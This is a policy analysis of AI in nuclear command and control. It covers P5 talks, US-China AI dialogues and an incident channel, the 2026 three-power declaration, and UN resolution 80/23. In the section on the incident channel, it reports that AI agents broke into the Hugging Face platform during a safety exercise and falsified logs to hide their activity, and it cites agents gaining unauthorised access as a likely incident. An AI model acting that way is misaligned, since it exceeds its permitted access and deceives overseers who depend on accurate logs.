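The glossary has no legal status, and according to both forewords, its definitions commit nobody to a position in negotiations. The first edition still took from 2012 to 2015, and the 60 terms in the second took from 2019 to 2021, even though the glossary's non-binding status should have made agreement easier.

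### Has AI been on the agenda?

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the five continued to meet, but less often. Countryman writes that they sent officials two ranks lower and discussed only nuclear posture and risk reduction. He calls these meetings the only meaningful contact between Russian and Western nuclear officials during that period. Some participants told him that the discussions were often more substantive than those at senior level.

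Russia chaired a working-level meeting in Riyadh on 29 February 2024 and another in Geneva on 23 July. Its public notices give the participants, dates and places but not what was discussed. China then took the chair and held a meeting of experts in Dubai on 4 December 2024, which it described as a candid discussion of nuclear doctrines. Vladimir Putin had approved a revised Russian doctrine two weeks earlier, so the other four had good reason to ask about it. The Chinese notice does not include whether they did or whether the Russians explained the changes.

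Britain took over in September 2025 and had held two meetings by the end of December. Its report to the 2026 NPT Review Conference listed the subjects as nuclear doctrines, perceptions of strategic risk and practical steps to reduce risk. Britain also supported a network of young experts from the five countries.

None of these public accounts mentions AI. The *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, and its partner, states that the official process does not include discussion of AI and nuclear weapons. In the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), Sahil Shah still found no structured P5 engagement on the subject in April 2026.

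The public record does not show that AI has ever been a formal agenda item at the five powers' meetings. The meetings are closed, so someone may well have raised it during a discussion of doctrine or risk without the public knowing. But a passing remark would be much less useful than a meeting to which governments sent people who understood the software.

### Five versions of human control

The five governments have made their promises about human control in national documents and in joint statements by smaller groups. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper, *Principles and Responsible Practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, to the NPT Review Conference, promising to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. In its defence AI strategy of the same year, Britain separately promised "human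 political control" of its nuclear weapons, regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems.

The Chinese and Russian positions are harder to establish. Saltini's 2023 study for the European Leadership Network, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, found that Chinese official sources stressed the human role in deciding to use weapons but did not directly address AI in nuclear systems. Chinese scholars and some military officers informally agreed that AI should not replace people in strategic decisions. Russia was even less open, although participants in its domestic debate generally agreed that people should have the central role in decisions on nuclear use. The study predates the November 2024 statement in which the American and Chinese presidents affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

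| Government | Promise or position | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision (2022) | Which actions are critical |
| United Kingdom | The joint pledge of 2022, and human "political control" of nuclear weapons | How much software may do below the political level |
| France | The joint pledge of 2022; according to Saltini, officials also promise that humans will always have a role | Whether having a role means being able to stop the process |
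| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, in a 2024 statement with the United States | Whether the promise covers warning and advice |
| Russia | People should be central to decisions on nuclear use, according to Saltini's summary of the Russian debate | What people must do, and at which stage |

The wording matters if a leader orders retaliation because a program reported an attack and nobody checked the report. The state would have kept a promise about "the decision to use nuclear weapons", since a person made that decision. It would probably have broken the 2022 pledge, because the report was critical to informing the decision and no person was involved in producing it. But if an officer had taken two seconds to click "confirm", the state could argue that it had kept both promises.

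Saltini reports that China has also asked nuclear-weapon states not to use AI-enabled systems to strike one another's strategic forces. China fears losing the weapons it would need to retaliate. The West's pledge to keep people in control of its nuclear weapons does not address this fear, because American officers could remain fully in control while AI helped them find Chinese missile launchers.

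The five powers have struggled to agree on a joint statement, even in vague language. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), a summary of an unofficial online meeting that June, records that the five governments had been unable to agree on a declaration on human responsibility for nuclear use. The organisers thought one should be possible because all five had already made such statements, either individually or, in the case of the United States, Britain and France, together. That seems to overstate what China and Russia had said, given how little Saltini had found in their official statements a few months earlier.

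Consensus would also favour the narrowest promise, which concerns the final decision alone and leaves out warning and advisory software.

### The Geneva roundtables

The June meeting was part of the Normandy P5 Initiative, which the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation, ran with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. Between 2022 and 2024 they held four roundtables in Caen and Geneva for experts from the five countries. Participants at the last one included political leaders, military officials, scholars and AI specialists. The initiative began with catastrophic risks in general, but after a productive session on AI in December 2023, the organisers devoted the following year to AI in nuclear command.

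Participants in the June meeting worried about the use of AI in leaders' briefings as well as about automatic launch. Many also wanted governments to discuss AI together with cyber and space security. This would be more realistic because an attacker could corrupt a warning program through a network or blind the satellite that feeds it. It would also be harder to arrange because the governments would have to agree on a larger agenda.

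The final roundtable opened in Geneva the same week the official delegations met in Dubai to discuss doctrine. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025), the experts wanted to keep neural networks out of military systems, especially nuclear ones, because they behave too unpredictably. The experts were more willing to accept rule-based software to aid decisions, as long as leaders could compare it with other sources. The organisers stress that participants disagreed on several points and that the summary does not represent a consensus. Excluding neural networks from all military systems was already unrealistic, since armed forces were using them to interpret images and guide drones.

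The framework that the Future of Life Institute and the Strategic Foresight Group published in February 2025 is less strict. It allows probabilistic AI, a category that includes neural networks, to detect threats if there is another source for comparison. Its other proposals include:

- an air gap, or physical separation, between the launch system and the systems for warning and decision support
- back-up programs that do the same task but learn from different data
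- a promise not to corrupt data in another state's nuclear command system or attack crisis communications
- AI terms in the P5 glossary
- a way to communicate quickly when an AI system malfunctions

The air gap would prevent a faulty warning program from sending a launch order by itself, the failure rivals tend to fear most. The program could still show a leader an attack that was not happening, and back-up programs trained on different data would do more to prevent that. A state could adopt both measures without telling anyone, but its rivals would be reassured only if they learned of the measures and believed they were in place.

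The promise not to interfere with nuclear command would probably be the hardest to obtain. Some governments will want to keep the option of disabling an enemy's command system in a war, and nobody could easily check whether they had given it up. The Future of Life Institute and its partner expect verification more generally to be particularly difficult, and they leave transparency for the distant future.

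Adding AI terms to the glossary would be much easier to start. The roundtable organisers thought that discussing terminology would help open the official dialogue, and the five already have an experienced working group. But that group has avoided terms as basic as "deterrence", so it might take years to define "human control", even if it defines technical terms such as "neural network" quickly.

### The European Leadership Network study

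Saltini's study compared the views of the five countries in more detail. With funding from the US State Department, the European Leadership Network asked non-governmental experts to review what officials and analysts in China, France, Russia and Britain had written about AI in nuclear decisions. The section on the United States drew on separate research using public documents. The experts presented their findings at one workshop, and scholars, defence practitioners and people from private companies attended a second.

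The second workshop included two simulated crises, in which participants believed that an adversary was using AI in its nuclear command system or had other AI-enhanced tools. Many participants preferred traditional systems to AI for both warning and analysis. Participants also wanted a separate warning system that used different data. They were more likely to trust AI when it supported what they already believed, and younger participants seemed more willing to trust it overall. This pattern suggests that an AI adviser could strengthen a mistaken belief even in people who don't trust it much, although two exercises with invited experts cannot show how leaders would behave.

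Saltini found that all five countries saw value in AI for early warning, surveillance, decision support and communications. None appeared to want complete automation of nuclear decisions. All were concerned that operators might trust faulty or poisoned data, and each feared that its rivals would adopt advanced AI first. This last problem is harder to solve because a government that suspects its rivals of moving ahead is less willing to slow down.

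They disagreed about what it means to keep a human in the loop, and their doctrines gave them different reasons to use AI. China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first would lead it to favour systems that detect an attack and help its forces survive, although analysts doubt whether that policy will last. Russian doctrine treats an attack on nuclear command as possible grounds for nuclear use, so Russia has a strong interest in keeping its communications working. Britain has to communicate with a submarine on patrol. The French were less concerned about AI itself than about other nuclear powers relying on it too heavily or using it unethically.

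These doctrines also affect how a rival would interpret a disclosure. Britain would probably alarm nobody by announcing that it uses AI to protect its communications with a submarine. But if a state that might launch on warning announced that it was using AI to analyse radar data faster, its rivals would want to know who checked the result and how long that person had to do so.

Saltini proposed a way to rate the risk of particular systems. One part of the rating assesses the model on how well people can understand its reasoning, how many kinds of task it can handle, how well it performs, how much it improves with more data and computing power, and how reliable it is. Reliability depends on how prone the model is to giving false answers confidently, how vulnerable it is to hackers, and whether people can steer its behaviour.

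The other part is what the model is used for in nuclear command and how much it does without supervision. Monitoring the condition of equipment has a low impact, analysing sensor data a moderate one, suggesting actions in a crisis a high one, and autonomous retaliation a very high one. A language model that predicted equipment failures would pose less risk than the same model advising a president, even though its reasoning would be just as opaque.

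Saltini offers no weights or thresholds, so governments would have to turn these categories into scores themselves and could easily reach different results. For example, one program could both analyse sensor data, which counts as moderate, and identify preparations for a launch, which counts as high. A government that wanted to use the program could choose the description with the lower rating.

Saltini wanted the five to use such a rating as the basis for a moratorium on large language models and similar systems in the most dangerous parts of nuclear command. It would last until people could fully interpret the models and developers had fixed their technical faults. This is more precise than a promise of human control because it applies to particular models in particular uses. But full interpretability is such a demanding standard that the moratorium might never end. Saltini also expected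 the pause to encourage talks on verification, so governments would have to begin it before they had agreed how to detect violations.

### Do the briefings prevent misunderstandings?

The official process has produced a glossary, a common outline for national reports, several joint statements and regular presentations on nuclear doctrine. Shah finds the presentations useful for basic familiarity but calls them "largely static". Officials describe their own country's doctrine without checking how the others have understood it.

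There is still a reasonable case for static briefings. Military planners make assumptions about what a rival will do, and an official who has heard that rival explain its doctrine several times is more likely to notice a change in the wording and knows whom to ask about it. Briefings might also make a leader less suspicious before an alarm sounds. This benefit is hard to demonstrate because there is no record of misunderstandings that were avoided.

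The main argument against relying on the briefings is that the audience may not believe them. Shah points out that they have not addressed the growing gap between what governments declare and the forces they appear to be building. China can explain its no-first-use policy every year, but an American planner who sees satellite pictures of new missile silos may still doubt it. Repeating a doctrine can even create false confidence if officials assume they understand it because the words are familiar.

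Shah suggests that each government should present its interpretation of another's doctrine and let that government correct it. The five could also walk through a hypothetical crisis and explain in general terms how their doctrines would apply at each stage. Both exercises could uncover misunderstandings that prepared speeches would leave hidden, though neither would prove that anyone was telling the truth. They might be difficult to arrange. Russia, and to a lesser extent China, has resisted new measures to reduce risk, although both have recently been willing to discuss specific tools. Britain has been cautious about widening the agenda or inviting more senior officials while the war in Ukraine continues.

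The unofficial talks have gone further on AI, but their findings may not reach the governments. Shah wants the organisers of such talks to brief P5 officials regularly. The American-Chinese glossary shows that governments can take up experts' work when it suits them, though a list of technical terms required much less of them than a moratorium would.

The briefings are worth keeping because they take little effort and maintain contact between people who might otherwise never meet. There is no public record of the five holding even a static briefing on AI. At a first one, each delegation could read out its government's promise of human control and explain whether it applies to the software that processes warning data, without having to describe the software itself.

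## What have Washington, Beijing and Moscow agreed to discuss?

On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised talks on nuclear risks, but their declaration does not mention AI. American and Chinese officials have held talks on AI since 2024, without Russia and outside the P5 process. By late 2026 the two governments had set up a dialogue, promised each other a channel for serious AI incidents, and once used the same sentence about human control of nuclear weapons.

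Most of the record of American-Chinese talks consists of readouts, the summaries each government publishes after a meeting. Each government chooses what to put in its own readout. Diplomats have probably negotiated any wording that appears in both. If only one government reports a promise, the other can later deny having made it.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Nuclear weapons mentioned with AI? |
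|---|---|---|---|
| California, November 2023 | Government talks should address the risks of advanced AI | The two governments will set up a dialogue on AI | No |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials compared approaches to AI safety and raised Chinese misuse of AI | Officials exchanged views and protested against American restrictions | No |
| Lima, November 2024 | People should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same sentence | Yes, by both |
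| Washington, September 2026 | An "SI Dialogue", meeting again "by" November, and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", meeting again "in" November, and a channel for "AI incidents" | No |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | In an interview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said people must be involved in major military decisions | Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control | No |

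### One sentence in two readouts

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their officials would hold talks on AI. Newspapers had predicted a joint pledge to keep AI out of nuclear weapons control, but neither government announced one.

Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the White House and the State Department. China's foreign ministry led a team that included officials responsible for science, economic planning and the internet. Earlier that month a State Department official had publicly asked China and Russia to match the American, British and French promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but China made no such promise in Geneva. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

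Washington and Beijing also briefly had a separate channel for nuclear talks. Their arms control officials met in Washington in November 2023, the first such meeting in almost five years. In July 2024 China called off the next round in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, China accepted a sentence on nuclear weapons that appeared in both governments' readouts. Pranay Vaddi, who then oversaw arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that the United States had worked for a couple of years to get it. He would not call it an agreement, but he considered it a win because China rarely commits itself to anything on nuclear policy.

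The American promise that served as the model began as a casual suggestion by Chris McGuire, who worked at the White House in 2021. He recalled proposing that the government rule out AI for decisions on nuclear use. Pentagon officials thought this was weird because they could not see why anyone would use AI that way. McGuire believes the promise got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review partly because those officials had more important arguments to win.

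The Lima sentence is narrower than the American promise because it leaves out warning and advice. American diplomats could quote it if China ever appeared to be automating launch, but it would help an American officer much less during an alert.

### Economic officials take over

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to Fudan University (2026), the visit brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue and promoted "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". In the summit documents, the phrase describes the whole relationship, including tariffs and drug control, so its use does not mean that anyone discussed nuclear forces.

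Reuters reported on 21 July that Washington and Beijing were planning an official dialogue on AI (cited in Asia Times, 2026). Chinese state media and commentators presented the plan as a sign of American anxiety, since China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai.

The dialogue began in September, during a round of trade talks led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. According to Lonergan, the American side proposed a dialogue in which the two governments would notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

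This is a marked change from 2024, when national security officials and diplomats ran the talks. Bessent manages much of the relationship with China and has direct access to the president, which may help the dialogue survive. But neither Bessent nor He Lifeng is in charge of a missile warning system, and their usual staff would not know how one works. Attaching AI to the trade talks also means that either side could withhold cooperation on AI during a tariff dispute. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

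Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the two governments' published texts side by side. They are so similar that officials must have negotiated them together. Both describe a dialogue for exchanging views on "risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The American text sets the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese text "in" November. The difference may reflect an American hope of meeting sooner, since US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer expected another meeting within a month.

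The larger difference is over what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", or SI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump prefers this term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The Chinese text kept "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying that it "respects the US side's wording", but the ministry did not adopt the term.

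The choice of term could affect which failures a government reports. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any person, whereas the Trump administration uses it for advanced AI in general. An official who wanted to avoid reporting a fault in an older image-recognition program could argue that the program was not superintelligence. The Chinese wording makes that argument harder because it uses "AI", though that term has no agreed definition either.

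The leaders also seemed to want different things from the talks. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi called for AI development to always remain under human control. China's readout of the meeting, which Lonergan quotes, added that the two countries could jointly prevent AI misuse. The White House lines on the dialogue and the channel do not mention misuse or human control.

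China also regards the bilateral talks as an addition to work at the United Nations. In Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman stressed the UN's central role in governing AI and said China was also willing to keep talking to Washington. Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, so he may accept only talks between the two governments, although China would probably accept a wider format.

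### Who would answer an alert?

Washington and Beijing have agreed to create a channel but have not published any rules for it. Bessent said either side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

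They also do not define "incident". Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gave different examples. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack shutting down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

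A false alarm in a nuclear warning system does not fit these examples well, and it also falls outside the American definition of a "control incident". Sisson said that an incident affecting nuclear command should be reported quickly to both countries' leaders, but an operator who believed the false alarm would not know there was an AI incident to report.

Washington and Beijing may also disagree about which AI risks are serious. Lonergan notes that China considers AI a risk to Communist Party rule as well as to international security. Chinese officials might therefore want to be warned about an American model that spread political material in China, but American officials would probably call that material free speech. If the channel carried such complaints, its staff could become slower to treat an alert as urgent.

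Greer said in ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead* that most governments have no AI department, so it is unclear whom a foreign official should call. Triolo suggested that technical staff could work from existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. These staff would understand a runaway commercial model, but they might lack the authority to call a missile command or the clearance to know what was happening there.

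Triolo also said both countries would first need domestic rules requiring their large AI companies to report serious incidents. Even then, a company might learn of an incident late. Reuters reported that when almost 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

Neither government has said whether the channel covers military systems. The American proposal to report "national security incidents" suggests that it might, but the September texts are too general to settle the question. At the same summit, the two governments agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If software in a Chinese command post failed, officials might have to choose between the AI channel,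 the military one and the existing defence telephone link. Choosing during an emergency would waste time, and each office might assume that another had sent the warning.

The channel could still help in some crises. For example, during a dispute over Taiwan, an AI agent run by an American company might break into a Chinese network that also serves a missile unit. Chinese officers could easily mistake this for the start of an attack. If American officials quickly supplied the network addresses the agent was using and a way to block it, the Chinese could check the explanation on their own equipment. A bare assurance that the intrusion was an accident would be much weaker evidence. Nothing published so far requires the sender to include those technical details.

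The plan to exchange testing practices is less firm than the plan for a channel. The September texts do not mention testing. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to discuss how to keep human judgement in command of the technology. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin, proposes that the next talks cover the similar subject of what developers must do before they release a system.

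Tests before release mostly concern commercial models. They would matter for nuclear risk if a military built a planning or intelligence tool on one of those models, because the tool would inherit many of the model's faults. This exchange would probably not cover a program that processes radar data, because militaries do not release such programs. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University have suggested more detailed rules for military and civilian incidents, but the governments have not adopted them.

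### Has the dialogue met again?

The dialogue has taken place at least once, in September. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gives 27 November as the agreed date of the next session. It describes the two teams working online and in person, under the trade consultation mechanism, to settle the agenda and participants. When Caixin published Abiri's commentary on the 24th, it still described the session as due in November. Both pieces appeared before the planned date, so they do not show whether the session took place.

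It was unclear which meeting the White House meant by the next exchange. The Korea Times took it to mean the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent said that meeting would advance the dialogue. But two presidents with an hour or two for Taiwan, tariffs and AI could not have settled who answers an overnight alert, which would require the officials' session.

Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In its report on Shenzhen, Reuters linked that meeting to tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, but gave no sign that the leaders planned to announce anything further on AI.

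### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent, who had accompanied Trump, told CNBC that the two presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later said that no major military operation should begin without a person involved.

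VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement on human control. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, but the article does not mention military decisions.

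Bessent was well placed to know what the presidents had discussed and had no obvious reason to invent the understanding, which also fits what both governments had said before. But in September the White House reported that Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", and the Chinese government kept using "AI". Xi may have made a sympathetic remark that the Americans took as a promise. Until China confirms the understanding, it is best treated as something the leaders probably discussed, and American officials should not assume that Chinese commanders have received new instructions.

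The scope of Bessent's wording is also unclear. A rule covering "any" military decision would conflict with existing equipment, such as the guns on some warships that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor would be too slow. A rule for "major" actions is more realistic, but someone would have to decide what counts as major. A commander might consider jamming a warning satellite minor, but the satellite's owner might disagree.

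The understanding adds nothing to the Lima sentence on nuclear launch, and may be weaker. Firing a nuclear weapon is plainly a major action, but the leaders in Lima called for human "control", whereas Bessent spoke of people being "involved". An officer who merely clicks "confirm" would be involved. The understanding could do more in conventional war, where it would stop either side from letting software alone order a large strike on, say, the other's missile bases or radars.

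Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, agreed with the idea in a VOA interview. He said the Chinese armed forces have tried to use AI to act faster than an opponent, and that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to depend on a machine's advice. He also complained that nobody has worked out enough concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. American and Chinese officers could use those scenarios to find out whether they agreed on what counts as a major action.

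Trump's own remarks give little guidance. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said both leaders wanted AI regulations. At the summit of Pacific leaders that week, he called the technology "almost completely good" and rejected international rules that might stifle it. On 20 November he said the two countries could work together on safeguards, but also that whoever won the race for SI would win overall.

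### The three-power declaration

After Trump and Xi met, Vladimir Putin joined them for the first summit of the three countries' presidents. Their declaration, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points. The first three concern reform of the United Nations, the supply of refined petroleum and limits on the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the presidents repeat that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promise "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

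The sentence about nuclear war dates from 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used it. In the five powers' statement of January 2022, it was accompanied by promises about unauthorised launches and targeting, which the new declaration leaves out.

The promise of a three-way dialogue is new, but the declaration does not specify when it will take place, which officials will attend or what they will discuss. The declaration does not mention AI, though a delegation could raise warning software or human control as part of "reducing nuclear risks". Russia has never joined the United States and China in a statement on either subject, so it would be a step forward even if all three only repeated the Lima sentence.

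Trump said at the summit that the three countries were "uniquely positioned" to discuss cutting the number of nuclear weapons and the risk of their use. But Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said that the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks, and that these would need more than "diplomatic theatre and photo opportunities" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit*, 2026).

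### The talks that stopped in 2022

The United States and Russia had a serious nuclear dialogue until 2022. Biden and Putin started it at their Geneva summit in June 2021, and their officials met in July and September. At the September meeting they created two working groups, one on principles for future arms control and the other on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects". The second group's topic was broad enough to include both cyberattacks on command systems and the use of software to help find missile launchers, but no public account shows that the group discussed AI.

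The officials met again in January 2022 to discuss Russia's demands for security guarantees in Europe. Washington suspended the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. The United States later offered to discuss nuclear arms separately from the war. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, rejected the offer in January 2024, saying Moscow could not discuss strategic stability while Washington was arming Ukraine.

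The expiry of New START in February 2026 ended the last limits on the American and Russian arsenals and any prospect of reviving the treaty's daily notices in their old form. It also ended the commission in which officials from the two countries met to settle questions about the treaty. The commission had not met since 2021, but it had given specialists from both sides a standing reason to meet. The new declaration gives them a reason to do so again, this time with Chinese officials present.

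Washington and Moscow have duty officers, agreed message formats and decades of practice in exchanging warnings, but they have announced no talks on AI. Washington and Beijing have talks on AI but much less of this practice. Beijing and Moscow signed an agreement in 2009 to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, and later extended it. A shared format for reporting AI incidents could draw on the experience of all three countries, but only if Russia were invited to help write it.

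### What China still refuses

Seven months before the declaration, China rejected a US proposal that sounds much like it. At the NPT Review Conference in April 2026, an American official said that Washington had proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability and arms control. Sun Xiaobo, China's director-general for disarmament, replied on 29 April that the proposal was an attempt to shift responsibility from the country with the largest arsenal. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) quotes him as saying that China "has no interest in" such attempts.

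Britain, France and the United States responded on 21 May with a statement encouraging all five recognised nuclear powers (the P5) to hold strategic stability talks. The dialogue promised in Shenzhen does not include Britain or France, so their officials would have to hear about it from the Americans or through the P5.

China objects mainly because its arsenal is much smaller. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. If all three accepted the same limit, China could keep building for years while the others dismantled weapons, which neither of them would allow. If all three froze their forces at present levels, China would have to accept a permanently smaller arsenal. Chinese officials therefore say that the United States and Russia should make deep cuts first.

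The White House's September fact sheet said that Trump favours three-way arms control negotiations, according to Segye Ilbo's *트럼프·시진핑, AI대화 구축 합의…"국제수로 통행료 안 돼* (2026). The Shenzhen declaration does not use the words "arms control" or "negotiations". Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), published in the Chinese state press soon after the summit, says three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic at this stage.

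China has thus softened its position slightly since April by accepting a three-way meeting on nuclear matters, though on a subject that does not require it to discuss the size of its forces. AI could therefore be one of the easier items to put on the agenda. China could promise that people will check a computer's warning before a leader acts on it without giving up any warheads, and its smaller arsenal gives it no reason to insist that the United States and Russia go first. The greater danger is that the Americans will use such talks to press for limits on warheads and the Chinese will stop attending.

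## What can the UN and countries without nuclear weapons obtain?

The talks that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised in Shenzhen leave out the other 190 members of the United Nations. Most of them have no nuclear weapons or missile warning systems, so they have no launch notices or warning data to trade. But they can pass resolutions, question the nuclear-armed states at treaty meetings and put the answers on the public record. Since 2025 they have tried to use these powers to learn more about AI in nuclear command.

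### What resolution 80/23 asks for

Mexico began consulting other governments in July 2025 about a resolution on the dangers of AI in nuclear command. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23. Klare (2025) notes in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that this was the Assembly's first attempt to address them. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), has nine paragraphs of preamble and only four of requests.

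The first four paragraphs of the preamble state that only eliminating nuclear weapons would guarantee that nobody uses them, that governments should consider proposals to prevent nuclear war, that measures to reduce risk are urgent but no substitute for disarmament, and that armed forces are adopting AI. The next two warn that AI could weaken human oversight, distort the information leaders receive and leave them less time to respond. They also warn that it could malfunction, be hacked, learn from biased data or generate false information.

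The Assembly then takes note of the sentence on human control that China and the United States issued in Lima, and urges other governments to make similar declarations. It also notes a broader promise by France and Britain, which covers actions critical to informing a decision on whether to use nuclear weapons, as well as those that carry it out. In the last paragraph of the preamble, it suggests that AI might help verify disarmament.

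In the first request, the Assembly "demands" that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. This goes further than the Lima sentence, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the resolution does not define control or oversight, so a government could argue that having an engineer inspect the software once a month counts as oversight.

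The resolution deals with information sharing in its second paragraph, which urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies promising that people will control and oversee any command system that uses AI, and that no such system will "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The Assembly also asks these states to tell "relevant forums" how they carry out the policies. Reporting would be voluntary and "without prejudice to national security", so each government could decide what to withhold. The resolution sets no deadline or format and does not name an office to receive the information. It is also unclear whether the request applies to India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, because diplomats usually reserve the term "nuclear-weapon states" for the five that the NPT recognises.

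An account of how a policy works would be more useful to a rival than the policy itself. Russia could, for example, confirm that Perimeter, the Soviet-built backup command system, cannot launch anything unless an officer in the bunker decides to. If an American president then learned in a crisis that Russia had switched Perimeter on, they would have less reason to fear that a faulty sensor could start a war. Russia would not have to reveal where the bunker is or what the sensors measure.

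In the third paragraph, the Assembly calls for existing disarmament bodies, treaty meetings and regional forums to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures. In the fourth, it puts the subject on its agenda for autumn 2026.

None of this is legally binding, as Mennesson and Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, point out. Mexico assured other delegations that the resolution would cost nothing and create no new process. This probably won some votes, but it also left nobody responsible for following up. Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text did not explain how the further work should proceed.

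### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The Assembly approved the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Another 22 members did not vote. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour, and six voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

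| State | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, France | Against | The text gives too little weight to the potential benefits of AI |
| Russia | Against | The resolution is premature, key terms have no agreed meaning, and the subject belongs mainly among nuclear-armed states |
| Israel | Against | Did not discuss the resolution in its speeches of 30 October and 3 November |
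| North Korea | Against | Did not discuss the resolution in its speech of 30 October |
| China | Abstained | Similar to those of the other recognised nuclear powers, according to RSIS |
| India | Abstained | Key concepts lack a common meaning, and AI could improve nuclear command |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text ignores AI risks outside nuclear command, and differences in how states run their systems and what they disclose, according to RSIS |

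Most of these reasons come from the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and voted on the draft on 31 October. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Russia's delegate objected the day before the vote to separating AI in nuclear command from the rest of strategic stability. He also argued that governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, so any promise about them would be open to different interpretations.

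Russia is right that governments have not agreed on these definitions, but the resolution called for common understandings, which would be a way to fix that. Russia also belongs to the P5 working group on nuclear terms, which has published two glossaries that define neither expression.

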